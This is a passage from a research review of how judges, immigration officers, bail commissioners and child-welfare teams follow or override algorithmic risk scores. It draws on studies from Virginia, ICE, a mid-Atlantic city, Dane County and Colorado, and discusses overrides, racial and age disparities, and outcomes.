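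Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those just above it, whose box was not ticked, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Age, race, prior convictions and the guidelines' recommended sentence did not jump at the cut-off, so there was no sign that officials had manipulated scores to move particular people across it. The box evidently influenced sentences, but only 44% of defendants with a ticked box were diverted. Prosecutors share responsibility for this, since most felony convictions come from guilty pleas and the parties often negotiate the sentence knowing the score.

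To find the overall effect, the two economists compared eligible defendants with those whose offences or records made them ineligible, before and after July 2002. The tool produced no net change in the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. This is compatible with the 6-point jump at the cut-off, because a jump can come from leniency on one side or severity on the other, and judges apparently took an empty box as a warning. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

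The state's other new tool, for sex offenders, could only recommend more punishment. A high score raised the top of the sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet after the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration for defendants convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points overall, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, in line with the blame model. People just above the first cut-off did receive sentences about 34% longer than people just below it, so comparing only these two groups would have suggested that the tool made sentencing harsher.

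Shifting jail time from low-risk to high-risk offenders did not detectably reduce crime, though it should have done so even with the same number of people behind bars. The 2019 paper estimated that the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. In the online appendix to the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the change at 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The tool's modest ability to predict reoffending may partly explain this result. Its AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing, and a more complex model that the researchers built from the same records and additional data reached only 0.59.

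### Young defendants and Black defendants

Judges' leniency toward young defendants also limited what the tool could achieve. Being under 30 added 13 points to a Virginia defendant's score, more than the nine points for five or more previous terms of adult incarceration. But among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23, whether or not the box was ticked.

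The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac then simulated full compliance, in which everyone with a ticked box avoids jail and everyone else receives a sentence based only on the risk score and the guidelines. The relative increase for young defendants would then have been 15 points, so judges' use of discretion prevented most of the tool's effect on the age gap.

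The 15 points measure a gap between age groups, which can widen without more young people going to jail. One simulation in the 2023 appendix keeps every defendant with a ticked box out of jail and leaves all other sentences unchanged. Incarceration among eligible defendants then falls by about 19 points, and the gap between young and older defendants widens by 12. No young person does worse than in reality, but older defendants gain more because more of them had the tick. Judges who overrode the advice therefore protected young people with high scores but also jailed many low-risk people, some of them young.

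Across the state, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a 12% relative increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences. Stevenson and Doleac then estimated the jump at the cut-off separately for each judge and repeated the analysis for the half of judges with the largest jumps. Among these judges, who responded most to the tool, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants' and their sentences lengthened by about 17%.

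The increase had two sources. Black defendants had higher scores on average, mainly because of previous incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. According to the 2023 appendix, Black defendants statewide received sentences about 12% longer than white defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge in the tool's first two years.

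The evidence about responsive courts is weaker than the evidence about age. The 4-point estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the jump at the cut-off is a noisy measure of how much a single judge used the tool. Judges who respond to scores may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag and decline to generalise from it.

### Did Virginia's judges lose interest?

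In their 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac also report that judges used the tool less over time. They measured the jump at the cut-off in successive two-year periods. It was largest in the first period, fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and smaller in the next. In most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have paid more attention to the tool while it was new and training was frequent, or may have tried it and not found it useful.

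The abstract of the 2019 paper reports that use appeared to decline, but the abstract of Stevenson and Doleac (2024), published under the same title, does not mention this. The 2023 appendix tests the other main results in many ways but does not analyze use over time. The evidence for a decline is therefore best attributed to the 2019 version.

The decline in the measured effect may reflect a change in the advice as well as in the judges. On 1 July 2004, just as the effect began to shrink, Virginia raised the cut-off by three points, so the box was now ticked for people with higher scores. The state had originally chosen the cut-off to identify the lowest-risk 25%. *Judging Risk*, a set of studies of how Virginia's judges use the tool, reports that 46% of eligible offenders counted as low risk by 2016. Judges who kept exactly the same standards would divert a smaller share of this wider group.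 They might also react less to a tick at the new cut-off, where defendants were riskier.

### When the institution changes the advice

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a much larger change to the risk tool its officers use when deciding whether to detain someone during immigration proceedings. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine in ten cases.

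In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after the policy change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, even though many more people now received one. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

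Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Once the tool stopped recommending release, an officer who wanted to release someone had to override a recommendation to detain. Removing the release recommendations could therefore matter even though officers had usually rejected them.

Virginia's judges were much more willing than ICE officers to depart from advice in either direction. Hausman suggests the difference might reflect judges' independence, since a judge decides alone while an ICE officer answers to a supervisor. ICE changed the risk scores at the same time as the release recommendation was removed, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The data also lack demographic information, so it is unknown whether removing the recommendation affected some nationalities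 or racial groups more than others.

ICE's change also complicates the idea that officials use these tools to assess risk. Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to obtain the agency's algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that political preferences drove its recommendations. Officers who kept following the tool after June 2017 were carrying out a new detention policy, whether or not they recognised it. An audit that counted only overrides would have found almost no change.

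### A two-month effect in Texas

Because Travis County, Texas, switched to risk assessment for bail overnight, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) uses the starting date as a cut-off. Release on a bond that required no money rose by 6.5%, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

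In Kentucky, part of the rise in release without bail remained more than four years after the law. In Texas, the change would have looked like a success in its first month, but an evaluation of the full first year might have found no effect. The Texas pattern looks like habituation, but before-and-after comparisons become less reliable over time because it gets harder to distinguish judges losing interest from changes in arrests, staffing or jail space.

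### Whether an override was right

These studies estimate average effects for groups, so they cannot show whether a particular judge was right to override a particular recommendation. Virginia's unchanged reoffending rate, for example, could mean that overrides made no difference, or that some prevented crimes while others caused as many.

The cut-off reveals some of the outcomes that selective labels usually hide. Virginia defendants just above it resembled those just below, except that judges incarcerated more of them. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing and 6 points less likely within seven. Incarceration therefore reduced later charges for people whose sentence depended on which side of the cut-off they fell.

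The comparison at the cut-off measures outcomes for defendants for whom the tick changed the judge's decision, and in those cases the judge followed the advice. Defendants whom the judge would have jailed or diverted regardless of the tick add nothing to the difference at the cut-off, and almost all overrides involve these defendants. The method therefore shows what happens when judges follow the advice, but very little about what happens when they override it.

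Stevenson and Doleac tested more directly whether judges override the score because they see risks it misses. If judges do this, their decisions should follow a better measure of risk. The researchers built an alternative score from a wider set of court records and found that it did not predict which defendants judges diverted once they accounted for the official score. This is some evidence that Virginia's overrides were not corrections to the tool's predictions. The test cannot rule out that judges used private information, such as a defendant's manner in court or an offer of work, because court records do not contain it.

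Even complete data on reoffending would not always show whether a judge was right to depart from the tool's advice. If a judge diverts a high-scoring 19-year-old out of leniency towards young defendants and the defendant steals again, the theft confirms the tool's prediction but does not show that the decision was a mistake.

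## Judges compared through random case assignment

If a court assigns cases more or less at random, every judge gets about the same mix of defendants, so outcomes for the people one judge releases provide evidence about similar people whom another judge detains. Researchers can use this to partly overcome the problem of selective labels and study whether overrides improve decisions.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges worked rotating shifts, day and night. Among people arrested at about the same time and place, chance largely determined which judge each person got. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

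Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The highest new-arrest score led to a recommendation to detain, and all other scores to a recommendation to release, often with regular check-ins. The report also gave facts that the scores left out, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. Judges generally decided from this report before a video hearing that lasted under five minutes.

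The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The advice still had some influence, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off between the two recommendations.

### Holding the release rate fixed

Raw rates of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again before the case ends) depend on both how many people a judge is willing to release and how well the judge can tell who is risky. A strict judge who releases only obviously safe defendants can have a low misconduct rate without being good at telling the others apart.

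Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the risk scores at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure is

judge's misconduct rate − misconduct rate under the rule,

with both rates calculated among released defendants. A judge who ranks people exactly as the scores do, but has a different cut-off, gets a zero. A positive number means that the judge chose less safely than the scores would have.

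Suppose an invented judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. "Low score" in the table means one of the 80 lowest.

| | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, judge releases | 70 | 9 |
| Low score, judge detains | 10 | unknown |
| High score, judge releases | 10 | 3 |
| High score, judge detains | 10 | unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The rule would have released everyone in the first two rows, so its rate depends on ten people who are in jail. If none of them would have committed misconduct, the rule's rate is 9 out of 80, or 11%. If all ten would have, it is 19 out of 80, or 24%. The judge's rate is lower than the rule's only if more than three of the ten would have committed misconduct.

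The range of possible answers is just as wide in the real data. When the researchers assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse than the scores could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Other judges released some of the low-score defendants whom this judge would have jailed. Suppose three judges release 85%, 90% and 95% of the low-score group, and 12.1%, 12.4% and 12.7% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through those points reaches 13.0% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. Because the court assigns cases at random, the same estimate applies to every judge.

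Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges and estimated that 13.0% of the lowest-scoring 80% of defendants would commit misconduct if released. At that rate, about 10.4 of the invented judge's 80 low-score defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released. Nine of those the judge did release committed misconduct, which leaves 1.4 among the ten kept in jail. The judge instead released ten higher-score defendants, three of whom committed misconduct. The judge's misconduct rate of 15% is therefore 2 percentage points higher than the rule's.

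The researchers repeated the exercise at nine cut-offs. The estimated misconduct rate rises from 11.5% for a rule that releases 69% of defendants to 14.7% for a court that releases everyone. A court that released any share of defendants at random would also expect a rate of 14.7%. The invented judge's rate of 15% is slightly worse than random release.

### How the judges did

On average, the misconduct rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been if release had followed the scores at the same release rates. After correcting for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the scores and 10% did better, while 69% did worse than random release. They report the same main results in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

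The average gap is the most precise of these estimates, with a standard error of half a point. The share of judges in the claim about random release is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. The estimate also falls to 41% if the researchers stop adjusting for differences between shifts, and rises to 92% if they replace the straight line with a more flexible curve. If only missed court dates count as misconduct, it is 20%.

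The published misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. If both are right, the detained defendants, about 17% of the total, would have had a rate of around 9%. The judges would then have jailed people who were safer on average than those they released, even though the jailed group had higher scores. That is possible, but if the 14.7% estimate is two points, or two standard errors, too low, the rate for detained defendants rises to about 20% and the judges as a group do better than chance.

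Angelova and colleagues also point out that the court could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. The number of incidents would still rise, from about 13 per 100 defendants when 83 are released to nearly 15 when all 100 are.

The differences between judges seem to be real. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose misconduct rate appeared to be 1 point worse than that of the scores in the earlier half were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half. But the estimates for single judges are generally too noisy for a court to identify its best judges.

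### What the better judges did differently

To look for explanations, the researchers divided the judges into 19 they call high-skill and 43 they call low-skill. The high-skill group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the scores was below 90%, so it is larger than the 10% of judges (about six) who beat the scores. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below that of the scores, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

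The two groups overrode the advice about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and similar records. The researchers then built a statistical model of each group's habits, using only facts that also went into the scores. If the judges had followed these models mechanically, both groups would have had almost the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than if they had followed the scores. The high-skill judges actually did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse. Something outside the recorded facts, most likely private information, was helping one group and misleading the other. However, part of this difference comes from how the judges were grouped, because a judge who was merely lucky with the people they released would be classed as high-skill and would also beat the model.

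Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this study's test of private information. The low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, though such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. For high-skill judges the difference was 3 points. But adding such details from the reports hardly changed the models' performance. The researchers mostly did not manage to record what the better judges were noticing.

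Low-skill and high-skill judges differed more clearly after alarming cases. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case gave almost no information about the next one. Yet over the following four shifts, judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points before returning to normal. The low-skill judges accounted for the drop. Their release rate was lowest two shifts after the event, when it was down by about 12 points, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). High-skill judges did not measurably react, although the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

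In this reaction, judges' harsh overrides of release recommendations rose by 10.6 points for non-white defendants but did not rise for white defendants. This unequal deviation lasts only a few shifts, so an annual audit could easily miss it.

Low-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same score. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Angelova and colleagues suggest that money bail makes release depend on a guess about what a defendant can afford, and the report did not cover ability to pay. Alternatively, supervision and treatment may prevent some misconduct, so the high-skill judges may have been lowering risk as well as predicting it, and the method cannot separate the two.

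Money bail also complicates the count of overrides. The researchers treat a defendant as released if they got out at any point before the case ended. Of those who got out despite a recommendation to detain, 82% did so by paying bail. Some judges in these cases may have set an amount they expected to keep the defendant in jail. If the defendant's family then found the money, the case still counts as a lenient override.

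Experience, sex, race, political party and time as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were 25 points less likely to be high-skill. With 62 judges and several characteristics tested, that difference could be due to chance, though a direct comparison of misconduct rates gave a similar result. A New York study, described by one of its researchers in Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue*, found that former prosecutors and police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention than judges without a background in law enforcement or legal services, and set bail about 32% higher. Those figures measure harshness, and a harsh judge can still rank defendants well. The mid-Atlantic result suggests that former police officers were worse at ranking them.

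### Whether misconduct is the right yardstick

These comparisons assume that a judge who releases riskier people predicts badly. The same assumption would make the Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants look like incompetence. Angelova and colleagues respond that the law differs, because a sentencing judge may weigh several aims while bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct.

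Judges may not follow that rule, so the researchers also compared them with the scores within groups of defendants. A judge who privately wants to keep 19-year-olds out of jail will release risky young people and detain safer older ones, and will do badly overall. That preference cannot distort a comparison among young defendants alone. Yet 84% of judges did worse than the scores among defendants aged 25 or under, and 90% did among older ones. The share never fell below 74% when the researchers split cases by race, education or seriousness of the charge. Judges might also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but the share was 94% when the researchers counted only violent arrests and 91% when they weighted each incident by its estimated cost to society.

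These checks make it unlikely that leniency toward the young explains the result, but they would miss a goal that doesn't follow the recorded categories. A judge who releases a single mother so that her children stay out of foster care, and detains a slightly safer man with no dependants, still looks like a poor forecaster. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), which discusses the Virginia evidence, argues that choosing an outcome to predict and a measure of accuracy is a value judgement. The equal-release-rate comparison keeps the number of people in jail constant, but it doesn't account for how jail affects the particular people detained.

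The extrapolation is better supported. In most of the lower-score groups, at least one judge released everybody, so the line does not have to extend far beyond the data. The researchers also tried stopping the line at the most lenient judge and assuming either the best or the worst about the few defendants that judge had detained. Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the scores.

All of these judges saw the scores before deciding, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have decided without the tool. The advice could have improved their decisions a great deal and still left most of them performing worse than the algorithm alone.

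### Election season

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) also studied whether judges use algorithmic advice better when voters are watching. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, they found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

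The study compares 17 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with 38 who were not, using 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. In the online appendix, Angelova and colleagues also check whether the candidates began receiving more serious cases before the election.

The tool did not become more accurate for a few months in 2017, so better information is a poor explanation for the change. The change fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model if an election raises the penalty judges face when they release someone against advice and the release fails. But the same pattern would appear if judges became harsher toward people with long records, because those people have high scores. Either way, a court that measured adherence only just before an election would overestimate how closely its judges usually follow advice to detain.

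### Judges' own rules

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for fixed rules in 22,361 misdemeanour bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The researchers fitted decision trees to each magistrate's decisions. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant. Trees of at most five questions in a row reproduced at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The study does not examine responses to a risk score, but if judges apply fixed rules of their own, their overrides should cluster in cases where those rules conflict with the tool's.

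That figure overstates how well the trees perform, because the researchers had first removed the 18% of cases that none of a magistrate's best-fitting trees could explain. Before the removal, the best tree for each magistrate was right in 60% to 99% of cases, depending on the magistrate. Some magistrates evidently follow something like a formula, while others don't.

When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, and two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. The researchers describe the second figure as close to random guessing. But magistrates refused release without upfront payment in 82.5% of all cases, and two magistrates refusing at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. The 55% must therefore partly reflect how often each magistrate grants such release, as well as whom they choose. Assignment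 was less random than in the mid-Atlantic city. A model given only the case details could identify the magistrate 13% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

The removed cases may be the most useful part for understanding overrides. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation for each. Some magistrates knew of charges in another county that were missing from the data. Two family assaults looked identical in the database, but the written reasons described much worse violence in the second, and only the first defendant was granted release without upfront payment. Other cases were clerical mistakes, including a form with two incompatible types of bail ticked. In a study of algorithmic advice, a mistake like that could count as an override.

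## Randomised trials in courts and public agencies

The mid-Atlantic study included no decisions made without the risk scores. A randomised trial provides such decisions for comparison. If chance determines which cases come with advice, the two sets of cases should otherwise be alike, so any difference between the decisions comes from the advice or from luck. Such trials are rare. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to test how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions in criminal cases.

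### Odd and even case numbers

At a defendant's first hearing in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay before release. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the last digit of the case number determined whether the commissioner saw the Public Safety Assessment. In even-numbered cases, staff printed a report with the scores and a recommendation and gave copies to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The software blocked printing in odd-numbered cases. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose them.

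Around the same time, the county also shortened the wait for a first hearing, introduced text-message reminders and stopped routine drug testing. These reforms affected odd and even cases alike, so comparing the two groups could separate the tool's effect from theirs, which would have been difficult in a before-and-after study.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report by Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, describes hearings of three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 defendants in an afternoon. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, held the overwhelming majority. Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missed court dates and the record behind it, then at pending cases, then at the new-arrest score. He mostly disregarded the violence flag. He also gave less weight to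 the recommendation, because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards and not from evidence. The trial therefore mainly measures how one person responded to the scores.

The report also affected defendants through decisions made by staff rather than the commissioner. Commissioners rarely specified how closely staff should supervise a released defendant. When they did not, staff applied the recommended level in even-numbered cases and used their own judgement in odd-numbered ones.

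In court, Hanson often asked lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the tool's report, and staff spoke up if a hearing was about to end without a mention of it. The tool could settle a doubtful case. Associated Press (2019) reported that another commissioner, Brian Asmus, described the release of a defendant with three pending cases and a missed court date as "a close call". Asmus said he would go along with the assessment and ordered a signature bond.

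### A modest shift in bail

The final results came in January 2024. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the report moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Defendants with higher scores got cash bail more often, and those with lower scores got it less often. They give the figures for people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6:

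| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report shown | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Report withheld | 58% | 19% | 23% |

According to Imai and colleagues, the county's rules recommended cash bail for everyone with this score. Commissioners who saw the report set cash bail in 55% of these cases, which an auditor would record as the adherence rate. But commissioners who did not see it set cash bail in 42% of cases, so the advice accounts for only 13 of the 55 percentage points.

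Greiner and colleagues also found that, in the first year's cases, the type and amount of bail varied less when commissioners had the report. The decisions were more consistent, but not necessarily better.

Outcomes for defendants did not change. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. Hanson, who believed the tool had improved his decisions, had told researchers in December 2019 that he would be "astonished" by a result like this.

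Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool did not distinguish well between defendants in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, missed court dates rose only slightly with the score. That comparison leaves out defendants who stayed in jail throughout. If commissioners had correctly identified the riskiest people and kept them in jail, leaving them out would make the tool look weaker than it was.

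The other explanation is that bail itself makes little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would get into trouble on one type of bail but not on another. Even at a score of 5, where the report shifted about 13 in 100 defendants from signature bonds to cash bail, a 5% response would prevent a new offence or missed court date for fewer than one defendant in 100. The trial could hardly have detected an effect that small. At the first year's pace of 2,262 arrests, it would have covered about 5,600 cases, and in a sample that size, chance alone can move the rearrest rate by about two points in either direction. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but only weak evidence against a small one.

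Dane County ended randomisation four years before the final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the report for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* summarises the null result and still describes the scores as available to commissioners.

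### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Equal rearrest rates do not show whether the report made decisions more accurate. A commissioner can err by granting a signature bond to someone who then commits an offence, or by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The first mistake is visible, but the selective labels problem hides the second.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, uses randomisation to get around this. The share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in odd- and even-numbered cases. Some of these defendants get a signature bond, and researchers can see that they stay out of trouble. The others have to post cash, and researchers can't see that this was a mistake. If the group with the report has one more visible success per 100 defendants, it must therefore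 have one fewer hidden mistake. Researchers still don't know the number of hidden mistakes, but they can estimate how much the report changed it.

The first-year counts that Imai and colleagues published are enough to try this:

| | Report shown (948 cases) | Report withheld (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 202 (21.3%) | 211 (22.4%) |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 503 (53.1%) | 494 (52.4%) |
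| Cash bail | 243 (25.6%) | 238 (25.2%) |

With the report, visible mistakes were 1.1 percentage points lower. Visible successes were 0.7 points higher, so hidden mistakes were 0.7 points lower. The total is about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 defendants, but the margin of error is around seven points in either direction, so these counts cannot show whether the report helped or harmed. The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and a court that considers unnecessary cash bail worse than a new offence would weight them differently.

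No defendant in the trial had bail set by the algorithm alone. If the algorithm would have recommended a signature bond for someone who got cash bail, the trial can't show what that person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore used the trial data to calculate the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. They found that showing commissioners the recommendations did not make their decisions more accurate, and that the recommendations on their own generally did worse than the commissioners. In the mid-Atlantic study, most judges did worse than the scores. That study held each judge's release rate fixed, while the Dane County comparison also tests the county's choice of cut-offs. A tool can rank people well and still come with recommendations that are too harsh. Imai and colleagues suspected that Dane County's recommendations were too harsh, unless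 a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary jail stay.

They also found hints of a difference by sex. Women received signature bonds in 84% of cases with the report and 79% without it, while men received them in 72% with it and 74% without. The first-year data included only 400 women, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The report had little effect on existing racial differences in bail.

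### A risk score for reports of child abuse

The Dane County trial changed some decisions without changing outcomes, while a trial in Colorado had nearly the opposite result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the Colorado trial, which took place in a large county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30%. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see risk scores only for randomly selected families. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

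The tool, which is related to the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, estimates the probability that the agency will place a child in foster care within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. A score of 15 means a 14% chance and a score of 20 means 48%. The estimate is based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and does not use the new allegation. The score came without a recommendation, and workers were trained not to decide on the score alone. A team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score after the team had heard the allegation, and the team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Their notes record the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

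Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large about one time in 20 for the index and about one time in 15 for injuries alone.

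The evidence is promising but fragile. The researchers specified the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the index that combines them. A plain count of these visits fell by 13%, a statistically weaker result. The estimated reduction in injuries has also changed, from 29% in an earlier version by Grimon and Mills, dated January 2025, to 21% in the February 2026 version. The later version leaves out 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. Foster care placements and new reports to the agency did not change detectably, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

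### Helping without being obeyed

The teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score, and high-scoring children were no more likely than others to be investigated in either group. Measuring only how closely decisions tracked the score would therefore have suggested that the tool had no effect.

A tool can still help staff choose better among children with the same score. Suppose a team receives 20 reports about children with the same high score and can investigate six. Without the tool, two of the six children it investigates are in danger. With the tool, four are, because the team spends less time piecing together each family's history and more time on what the caller said. The team reaches twice as many children in danger without changing the investigation rate at that score.

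Grimon and Mills test whether the score improved teams' choices with a comparison much like the one in Dane County. Both groups of children faced the same dangers on average before teams made their decisions. If the children whom teams decided not to investigate later come to less harm in one group, that group's teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. Harm among the children not investigated was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available to teams, compared with 6% when it was not, although the investigators did not normally know the score themselves.

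These estimates imply that investigations had a large effect. If the 70% of children without an investigation were safer by 0.06, the 30% with one must have started out about 0.14 more at risk. For total harm to fall by 0.05, the average investigation must have prevented around 0.17 standard deviations more harm than one in the other group. That is possible if visits help most when a child is in immediate danger. But the index was only 0.46 higher for children in foster care than for other children, so 0.17 is a lot to expect from an investigation, and the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

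When the score was available, teams mentioned siblings or custody in their notes about 7% more often and used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", 6.5% more often. The researchers chose these word lists themselves, so this is at most suggestive evidence of what changed. The benefit was concentrated in harder cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The tool may have freed attention for difficult judgements or, more simply, seeing any number may have reminded the team to think about the family's past.

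The team had good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, regardless of history, and rules it out for others. The agency already knew many of the high-scoring families, and within the previous year it had investigated 30% of the children with the top score. The score estimates only how much danger a child is in, so the team has to judge how much another visit would help.

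### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial offers unusually direct evidence about overrides, even though the tool made no formal recommendations. Teams decided not to investigate some children with the top score of 20. When teams did not have the tool, these children later suffered harm about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 0.1 when teams could see the score. The difference is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It suggests that workers who knew the score and disregarded it usually had a sound reason, and that a rule forcing them to investigate every top-scoring child would have added little.

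Grimon and Mills also estimate what would have happened if the score alone had picked the 30% of children to investigate. The outcome is known where the teams and the score would have agreed. For children whom only the teams chose, the researchers assume that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the score would have chosen, they try a range of possible benefits from a visit. Even with the assumption in the algorithm's favour, teams with the tool did slightly better unless a visit reduces harm by an implausibly large amount, but the difference is within the margin of error. The evidence on child safety therefore does not fully support the abstract's statement that people and algorithm together would outperform automation. There is stronger evidence that the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and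 low-income families than workers did without the tool.

### Racial gaps in the Colorado trial

Workers who couldn't see the tool's scores investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 60 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared when workers could see the scores. A low score may have led them to reconsider an alarming first impression. Harm did not detectably rise among the Black children they no longer investigated.

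This would be a striking case of a tool reducing unequal deviation, but the evidence comes from very few families. The trial included 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison contain as few as 23. Reports listed more than two children on average, so 23 children may represent only about ten households.

Gaps in later harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families all appeared to shrink by at least half. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Grimon and Mills reported a highly significant joint result in earlier versions of the paper, but have since traced it to a software error.

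### When supervisors did follow the score

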